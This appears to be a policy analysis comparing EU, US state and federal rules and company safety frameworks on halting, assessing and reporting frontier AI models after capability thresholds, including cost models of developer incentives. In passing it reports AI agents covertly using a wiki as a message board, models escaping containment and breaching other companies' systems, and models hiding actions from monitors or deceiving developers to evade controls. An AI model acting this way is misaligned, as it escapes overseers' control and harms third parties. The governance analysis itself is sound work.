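Signatories promise not to continue developing a model, offer it on the market or use it unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. "Use" appears to include the developer's own use, since the framework must take account of models a company is using as well as those it is developing or selling.

The judgement must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone might get around. If the developer can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must also act before that happens, which few company frameworks require.

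After a negative judgement, the developer must make the risk acceptable before it proceeds. It must withhold the model from the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safety or security measures, then identify and analyse the risks again and make a new judgement.

This rule amounts to a pause in development, internal use and release until the developer can justify continuing, but the developer writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the rule. If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, the restrictions the code lists all concern the model's availability on the market. The code describes no procedure for stopping training or internal use.

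The timing of assessments weakens the rule further. The developer must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again after certain later changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the process as tied to major deployment decisions. During training, the developer only has to run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a set amount of time or computing. Bad results should lead to a deeper assessment, but a company could train a model for months without making the formal judgement that would require it to stop.

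OpenAI's summary also emphasizes release. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development and internal use. The summary doesn't state that OpenAI will stop training when the risk is too high, although the code implies it.

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, it could presumably foresee that the model's risks might soon be unacceptable without new safeguards. It let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. Continuing would satisfy the code if OpenAI had judged that those controls made the risk acceptable, but OpenAI published no such judgement for training.

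### What goes into a Model Report

The code's equivalent of a safety case is the Safety and Security Model Report. A developer must create it before placing a model on the market and give the AI Office access to it by the time it does so. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first, so the developer can submit it and release the model on the same day.

The central part is a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

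Most of the rest is evidence. The developer describes the model, its uses and its safeguards, and supplies all test results relevant to the risks. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which make it harder to present only flattering examples. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully drawn out. The developer also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers.

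A separate part covers developments that could change how companies assess or control risk in general. Examples include a more efficient way of training models and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment and the update before making the changed version available. In other cases, such as a serious incident, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. The developer must also update the report on its most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will replace the model within a month.

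### The 15-day delay

Under the code, a developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim Model Report "without delay". The stated purpose is to make it easier to place the model on the market.

The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and information about wider changes in risk. The model description, test results, account of the safeguards and outside reports can follow later. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, the AI Office receives the argument of a safety case at release but may have to wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

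The code is less clear about whether the developer may also finish writing the full report during those three weeks. It allows a delay in "providing" the report, but a separate commitment requires the developer to create it before placing the model on the market. On a strict reading, the report must exist on release day and only its delivery can be late. But a company with a finished report would have little reason to delay sending it, so the provision makes more sense if it also allows some drafting after release. On either reading, the developer must complete the full risk assessment before release.

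The good-faith condition gives the AI Office some control. For example, it could refuse the extra time to a company that had previously sent misleading reports. However, the code doesn't list criteria for good faith or require the developer to apply for the delay in advance, so a company might release a model believing it qualified and learn afterwards that the AI Office disagreed.

The delay matters most if the developer publishes the weights, because it can't withdraw them if the evidence turns out to be poor. The provision doesn't exclude such a release.

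Developers can use the same delay for updates. They normally have five business days to submit an update after approving it internally, so with the extra 15 they could take 20. If the change is deliberate, the new version may already be on sale during that period.

### From notification to the full report

Suppose a company that has never had a model with systemic risk plans a short training run. On 21 December 2026 it learns that the run will exceed 10^25 calculations. It then uses all the time the rules allow, but releases the model as early as it can.

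| Date | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will meet the condition |
| 1 February | Approves its safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 February | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after approval |
| 15 February | Releases the model and submits an interim report | Interim report due without delay |
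| 8 March | Submits the full Model Report | 15 business days after release |

The process takes 63 days from notification to the full report. If tests on 18 January suggest that the model has crossed the company's highest biological tier, none of the deadlines in the table changes. The AI Office receives the company's argument about the risk 28 days after the tests and the full evidence 49 days after them. Without the interim report, it would have received both on 15 February.

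Between 18 January and 15 February, the code still requires the company to judge the risk acceptable before proceeding, and the company may need to build safeguards first. If that takes until April, the release moves to April, and the full report can follow three weeks later. The code sets no time limit on this work, so a company that needs longer does not have to rush out a poor safety case.

An established developer will usually already have an approved framework, so its next model adds deadlines only for the notification and the two reports. The developer could finish its risk assessment on a Friday, release the model the following Monday, and provide the evidence later.

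### What the Commission can demand or restrict

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers, which rest on four articles of the Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it test a model or have someone else test it. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

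Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model.

An order under Article 93 usually follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could produce safeguards sooner than a legal dispute would, but the developer can keep selling the model during the talks. The Commission's capacity is also limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

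So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

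In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the matter. The code gives developers five days from learning of their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach to file an initial report, but it isn't clear that this use of a wiki would count as such a breach. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 11 September, Regnier pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

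*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays an unverified press report that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that by November all the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was still analysing their replies.

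On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She told reporters that a formal investigation was a possible next step (quoted in ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

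Later that month, Uuk reported on an open letter from several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories urged the EU to move from questions to evaluations and, where necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They also urged it to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing and test results. That would address a weakness of the Model Report, which relies heavily on information from the company that wants to sell the model.

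### Models used only inside the company

The code appears to cover internal use, but a company has strong grounds to argue that the Act does not. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, adds that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A voluntary code can't extend the law beyond these limits.

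The recital leaves room for disagreement. If employees use an unreleased model to write the code for a product sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the internal process is essential to that product. That argument would be harder to make about a model that only suggests research ideas.

Even if the code applies, a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, never triggers the requirement for a Model Report. The AI Office might still learn something about such a model indirectly, because a developer reporting on a marketed model must describe how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. But the description only has to be high-level, and the developer doesn't have to justify the internal model's risks.

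OpenAI reads the code narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It might therefore cover a model that hides its actions from monitors while staff use it. Its stated scope doesn't include an employee misusing an unreleased model to design a weapon.

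Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release. In October, however, an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. The objection is that a developer doesn't place a model on the market by losing control of it. The Commission can reply that the exemption protects research inside a laboratory, and that an attack on another company's servers is no longer research in any ordinary sense. The question also affects Google. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during one of Google's cybersecurity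 tests.

Even if the Commission's interpretation prevails, it applies to an internal model only after containment has failed. That makes it useful for investigating an incident and demanding repairs, but it doesn't require the developer to show beforehand that the model can't escape. According to Constantin, though, the AI Office's first requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

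The Commission's strongest powers also work best on released models. It can withdraw a model from sale only if the model has been on sale. An order to reduce risk might in principle require better monitoring or isolation inside a company, although the company could contest it on the grounds already described. In October, Virkkunen argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company could follow her advice and still give the system to its entire research staff without having to send the Commission a Model Report.

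## American state laws and federal bills

The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that would have barred developers from using dangerous models for practical work, even internally. European law hardly restricts what companies do with such models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and New York replaced its rule in March 2026. The laws now on the books in California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

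All five texts in the table apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. None sets a capability threshold. In each, the developer makes the first judgement about safety, and the state's attorney general can challenge it in court.

| Text | Main triggers | Allowed before the developer finds the model safe enough | Deadlines | Highest civil penalty | Status |
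|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Start of training; first practical use or release | Training and evaluation | Shutdown capability before training; signed statement within 30 days of first use or release | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Release to outsiders | Anything the company's own framework permits | Public report by the day of release; summaries on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
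| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | First practical use or release | Training, development and evaluation | Safety protocol and safeguards before first use or release | $10 million, then $30 million | New York replaced it in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | Release to outsiders | Anything the company's own framework permits | Public report by the day of release; summaries on internal use every three months or on an agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
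| Illinois SB 315 | Release to outsiders | Anything the company's own framework permits | Public report by the day of release; yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |

### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed its first duties before training began, when nobody can yet test the model. The developer needed security for the weights, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model also had to be able to shut down their customers' work.

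The bill let each developer decide when a shutdown was necessary. The developer had to describe those conditions in its protocol, state the protocol's requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check them, and follow the protocol as written. Every covered company would therefore have needed a legally binding clause similar to OpenAI's halt clause. A company could still have chosen lenient conditions, but a court could have considered the protocol's quality when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

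The developer had to meet stricter requirements before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it for practical work.

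Under this rule, a company whose model set off an alarm could have kept training and testing it. But employees could not have used the model to write the company's software or design the next model until the company had judged the risk reasonable. The rule would have covered Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The bill set no minimum length for the assessment, so Anthropic could have argued that its 24-hour review was enough. However, a senior officer would then have had to sign a statement on the model's risks and send it to the attorney general within 30 days. Anthropic took longer than that to publish its full analysis.

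The exemption for training was incomplete because the bill also assumed a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a company with poor security had kept training a model after alarming results, the attorney general could have argued that it broke this duty. The bill contained no procedure for deciding when training had become unreasonable, so a judge would probably have considered the question only after the training run was over.

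The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, including one to stop a particular use. Fines tied to the cost of computing would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Unlike a fixed sum, a fine that grows with the size of the run remains significant as models become more expensive.

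Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he convened a group of experts to propose some. The committee described the next bill, SB 53, as narrower and "light-touch". SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous use and release.

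### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

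California's SB 53 lets developers decide what they may do between crossing a capability threshold and completing a safety case. A framework that lets staff keep training and using a model while others investigate it satisfies the law just as well as one that requires a halt. The state therefore enforces whatever rule the company has chosen, if it has chosen one.

The first fixed deadline is the day of deployment, by which a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, and neither does internal use, however extensive.

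The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. If a company reports at the end of each quarter and its staff start using a model on 1 April, the state may first learn of the risks on 30 June, 90 days later. The office can't approve or forbid the use, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company that hasn't assessed a model could also argue that it has nothing to send, because the law refers to "any assessment".

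A company that discovers it has crossed a threshold doesn't have to report this separately. SB 53 requires it to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incidents that qualify involve death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. A model that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not meet this definition. OpenAI has since argued for a rule to cover such cases. Lehane writes that the company advocated in California for requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models circumvent and whose protected systems or confidential information the models access, alter or destroy.

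### How New York dropped its limit on deployment

The original RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model but excluded training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

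The Act imposed no duties before training, so a developer could have started a training run without a plan for stopping it. But its definition of deployment could have included using AI to do AI research. The exception for development covered work on "the frontier model". If a developer's employees used one model to build the next, the attorney general could have argued that the developer had deployed the first model and needed to show that its risk was reasonable. The Act explicitly exempted evaluating other models, so staff could still have used their strongest model to test others.

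The 2025 Act became law, but in January 2026 its sponsor introduced a bill to replace its contents with a text much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) does not prohibit deployment at unreasonable risk, defines "deploy" as only giving outsiders access, and no longer lets the attorney general seek an injunction. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

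New York is still stricter than California in several ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it needs the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. It could ask for more information about internal models, but the law gives it no express power to make a company wait for approval.

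The new text contains one outright ban on development. A large company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners, offices and contact persons. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York can therefore fine a company for training a model without filing this statement, but it has no equivalent penalty for training a model that the company knows to be dangerous, unless the company's own framework forbids it.

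### Auditors in Illinois and California

Under Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying with the law's framework requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

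Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirements. The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

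SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, but it would have banned dangerous use as well. In Illinois, the auditor doesn't approve a model before release or decide whether it is safe enough. Suppose a company's framework requires it to stop training a model in February 2028, but it continues. If the auditor reports in December, the public may not learn of the breach until January 2029, by which time the model could have been on sale for months.

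The prospect of an audit may still change what the company does in February, because its managers know that someone with access to its records will examine the decision. An audit can also give the attorney general evidence that would be hard to get from outside the company. Audits work best if the framework is precise.

Employees could reveal a breach sooner, because California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties.

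California's legislature passed two further bills on auditing in 2026. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Both were awaiting Newsom's signature on 9 September, when Lehane announced OpenAI's support.

As Lehane describes them, the bills concern who may assess a developer, and neither requires the developer to wait for an assessment before using or releasing a model. They could still make the Illinois audits more useful. An audit is of little use if the auditor can't tell good containment from bad, and many companies may be looking for competent auditors at once as 2028 approaches. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require the assessments, under uniform national standards for qualifications, security and access.

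### Does ignoring a halt clause break the law?

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty under all three state laws. If the framework requires the company to stop training and it continues, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm or that the model was dangerous. The laws therefore give legal force to previously voluntary promises, but only those in the framework the company maintains under the law. The halt clause may be in a different document.

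OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California requires, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. The halt clause is in the Preparedness Framework. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises only to withhold deployment. OpenAI could therefore ignore the halt clause and still argue that it had complied with the framework covered by SB 53.

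OpenAI probably has a better argument than the attorney general on whether SB 53 makes the Preparedness Framework binding. The law requires each company to publish "a" framework, and OpenAI has identified a different document as its own. Making every voluntary safety policy binding would also give companies a reason to publish less. The attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework fits SB 53's definition of a framework, which is documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

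California and New York also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document or speech. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". If a company made such a statement while knowingly ignoring its halt clause, the attorney general could sue over it. The company would have a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The Astra episode showed that people can reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's clause required.

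A company can also avoid a breach by changing its framework. The state laws require it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but not to announce the change in advance. If a framework required a company to halt a training run on 1 March, the company could adopt a weaker version that morning, continue training, and publish the new text on 31 March. Critics could then attack the justification, but the model would already have had another month of training. A rule that changes weakening protection take effect only after publication would close this gap without delaying urgent improvements.

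Much of the language in company frameworks is too loose to enforce in any case. For example, OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This describes past practice, so OpenAI wouldn't clearly break it by acting differently next time. Meta's promise to secure Critical models only as far as "commercially practicable" would also be hard to enforce.

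California's maximum fine for a violation, even a clear one, is less than a day's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, which is about $1.4 million. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies whether each day of forbidden training counts as a separate violation. Neither law provides a power to order a company to stop, though both leave other laws in place. A halt clause in a California framework is legally binding, but the fine alone would do little to deter a company that would lose months of work by obeying it.

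### Federal bills on evaluation before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days after the law passed to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, potentially including the code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model in interstate or foreign commerce, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

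A daily fine would put much more pressure on a company than the state penalties do. Over the 25 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its determination, the minimum fine would total $25 million. The federal government would also test models itself, whereas the states receive the developer's own account.

The bill would require a developer to take part in the programme in order to release a model, but wouldn't require the model to pass the tests. As worded, it would let a developer that cooperated fully release a model even if the results alarmed the department, though those results could still lead Congress or another agency to act. The ban applies only to deployment, so training could continue during the tests. If a company kept a model in-house, the bill would give the government information about it without clearly limiting how employees may use the model.

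Congress had not passed the bill by September 2026, when Lehane urged lawmakers to act before the end of the session. He wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI's plan includes common testing, independent assessments and rules for reporting incidents. Lehane also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which would apply to training as well as release.

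Any law that makes release depend on a government finding needs a rule for when the agency misses its deadline. Requiring the developer to wait could hold up a safe model indefinitely if there are too few testers, while treating silence as permission could allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency was busy. Letting the agency extend the deadline once, with published reasons, would limit both problems if it had enough staff to use the extra time. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill largely avoids this choice because it doesn't require a favourable result.

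A federal law could also replace some state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California and New York can accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of their own. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will treat a federal system as equivalent only if it also requires independent audits. A federal law without that requirement would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place unless Congress expressly overrode them.

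### The White House accord and Florida's motion

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". However, California's ban on misleading statements could apply if a company falsely claimed to be managing catastrophic risk as the accord required.

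In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took a more forceful approach by asking a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails, according to thezvi. Unlike the state laws, the order would stop development first and let it resume only after that approval. It would not depend on a capability threshold or on OpenAI's framework. Uthmeier relied partly on OpenAI's own warnings about the dangers of AI and its calls for regulation, arguing that OpenAI and its fellow defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

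In the motion, Uthmeier also sought to stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT to children and from designing it to encourage engagement. thezvi thought Uthmeier was conflating many issues and was unsure whether the case had merit. Other commentators doubted that the order would be compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court would also have to decide who could approve the guardrails and whether "development" includes safety training.

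OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's interests, but an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to continue. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause mainly for that reason. thezvi welcomed the reply partly because companies that privately agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. He thinks they avoid that problem if they accept common limits in response to a law or a lawsuit.

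## How the rules compare and what they reward

A developer that suspects its model has crossed a capability threshold faces very different restrictions depending on which policy or law applies. The table compares the main rules as written and excludes anything companies have done voluntarily.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Training | Internal deployment | External deployment | Who decides | Deadline | If the safety case fails |
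|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Staff can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | No comparable new model until security meets the standard | With interim measures | With interim measures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | Withdraw the model; delete the weights if security is the problem |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic judges a model significantly riskier or more capable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a published analysis | The same two executives | 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model | Delay only if a competitor condition applies |
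| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical level | OpenAI's determination | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Only with sufficient safeguards | Only with sufficient safeguards | Chief executive, with advice from a staff group | None | Release waits; no procedure for training |
| OpenAI's training rule, September 2026 | Plan for a major reinforcement learning run | Only after approval | Not covered | Not covered | Three senior leaders, each with a veto | None | Pause the run and possibly roll the model back |
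| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Alert threshold, then main threshold | Allowed if security is adequate | Allowed, except high-risk use past an AI research threshold | Only after approval | An unnamed "governance function" | None | No release; training may continue |
| Meta, 2026 | High or Critical rating | High: allowed. Critical: only with validated safeguards | High: unclear. Critical: only with validated safeguards | Only with validated safeguards | A responsible executive | None | No release; at Critical, development stops too |
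| EU code of practice | Developer judges the risk unacceptable, or soon to be | Barred, but with no procedure for stopping | Barred, if the Act applies | Barred | The developer; the Commission can restrict or recall | Full report up to 15 business days after release | Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California and New York laws | Whatever the company's framework names | As the framework permits | As the framework permits | As the framework permits, with a public report | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Report by release day; internal summaries about quarterly | A fine if the company breaks its own framework |

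None of these rules sets a date by which the developer must either finish its safety case or stop. The only deadlines are for reports. Most of the rules also let the developer decide when its duties begin, though OpenAI's training rule does not.

The people who make these decisions are usually also responsible for the company's release schedule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. This section therefore considers what a developer would do if it followed each rule to the letter and considered only its own costs.

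### A hypothetical model of the costs

Suppose a day of unrestricted work with a new model is worth 1 unit to its developer. A test gives the first credible sign that the model has crossed the capability threshold on day 0, and staff finish the safety case on day 30. The developer loses 30 units if it halts all work with the model for those 30 days, but only 6 if it continues under interim safeguards that reduce the value of the work by 20%.

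All these numbers are hypothetical. OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring refers to extra computing, which these numbers don't measure. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure that could replace the hypothetical units.

Now suppose the halt begins only when the developer makes its determination, and staff work on the safety case from day 0. If the developer delays the determination until day 20, the halt lasts 10 days instead of 30, which saves 20 units. If it waits until day 30, it can announce the crossing and the finished safety case together, and no halt occurs. In general, a delay of *d* days saves *c* × *d* units, where *c* is the number of units lost per day of restriction and *d* is at most 30.

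The delay saves money only if staff use the time. A developer that ignored the warning for 20 days would postpone its 30-day halt without shortening it.

| Rule | Cost if declared on day 0 | Cost if declared on day 20 | Saved by waiting | Gained by finishing a day sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt from the determination | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Interim safeguards from the determination | 6 | 2 | 4 | At most 0.2 |
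| Halt from the first credible sign | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Interim safeguards from the first credible sign | 6 | 6 | 0 | At most 0.2 |

Requiring a halt once the developer determines that a model has crossed the threshold gives it the strongest reason to delay that determination until its safeguards are ready. In the meantime, the model runs without the required protections. Requiring interim safeguards instead weakens the reason to delay, but also the reason to finish the safety case. If either requirement takes effect at the first credible sign of a crossing, the developer gains nothing by delaying the determination.

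A penalty could also cancel the gain, but it would have to be large. If outsiders have a one in four chance of discovering the delay, the penalty must exceed 80 units to make a 20-day delay unprofitable under the halt rule, or 16 units under interim safeguards. At $5 million a unit, 80 units is $400 million, while California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million.

### Testing late

If duties begin at the first credible sign, a developer can postpone them by not looking for one. Suppose a test is due when a training run has 20 days left, and the test would set off an alarm whenever staff ran it. The rule halts training after an alarm and blocks release until the safety case is complete, but does not limit internal use.

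If staff run the test on time, training stops for 30 days while they write the safety case, then resumes and ends on day 50. If they test only after training ends on day 20, they finish the case on day 50. The developer can release the model on day 50 either way, but testing late gives it a finished model for its own use 30 days sooner.

The result changes if training may continue under interim safeguards. If staff test on time, they can write the case while the run continues, and the developer can release the model on day 30. Testing late still delays the release until day 50, so the developer gains 20 days of sales by testing promptly. This is a strong argument for letting training continue, although it depends on a case begun on a half-trained model still holding for the finished one. The drawback is that the model becomes more capable before anyone has approved its safety case.

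A rule that halted training could avoid the problem by restricting internal use as well, since staff would then gain nothing from having the finished model on day 20. It could also set in advance when tests happen, as Anthropic did in 2023 by tying them to computing power and the calendar.

### Keeping a model internal

Most of the rules in the table restrict release more than internal use. Suppose internal use accounts for 0.7 of the daily unit and sales for 0.3, and writing a safety case takes staff time worth 15 units. If only a release requires the case, the developer needs 50 days of sales to recover the cost. It finishes the case on day 30, so the model has to remain competitive until day 80.

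If a successor replaces the model on day 60, the developer earns only 9 units from sales and would have been better off not writing the safety case. The incentive to keep a model internal therefore grows as developers replace models faster. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

Companies need revenue, which limits this strategy. A company that sold nothing would struggle to pay for its computing, so a developer is more likely to keep one or two models internal and sell others. It would probably keep the models most useful for research, which are also the ones whose internal use most needs a safety case.

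### Interim safeguards without a deadline

In the cost table, a developer working under interim safeguards gains at most 0.2 units a day by finishing its safety case, and only if it can then remove the safeguards. But the approved case will normally depend on permanent ones. If these cost 15% of the work's value instead of the interim safeguards' 20%, the developer gains 0.05 units a day and needs 300 days to recover the 15 units it spent on the case. If they cost 25%, it loses money by finishing.

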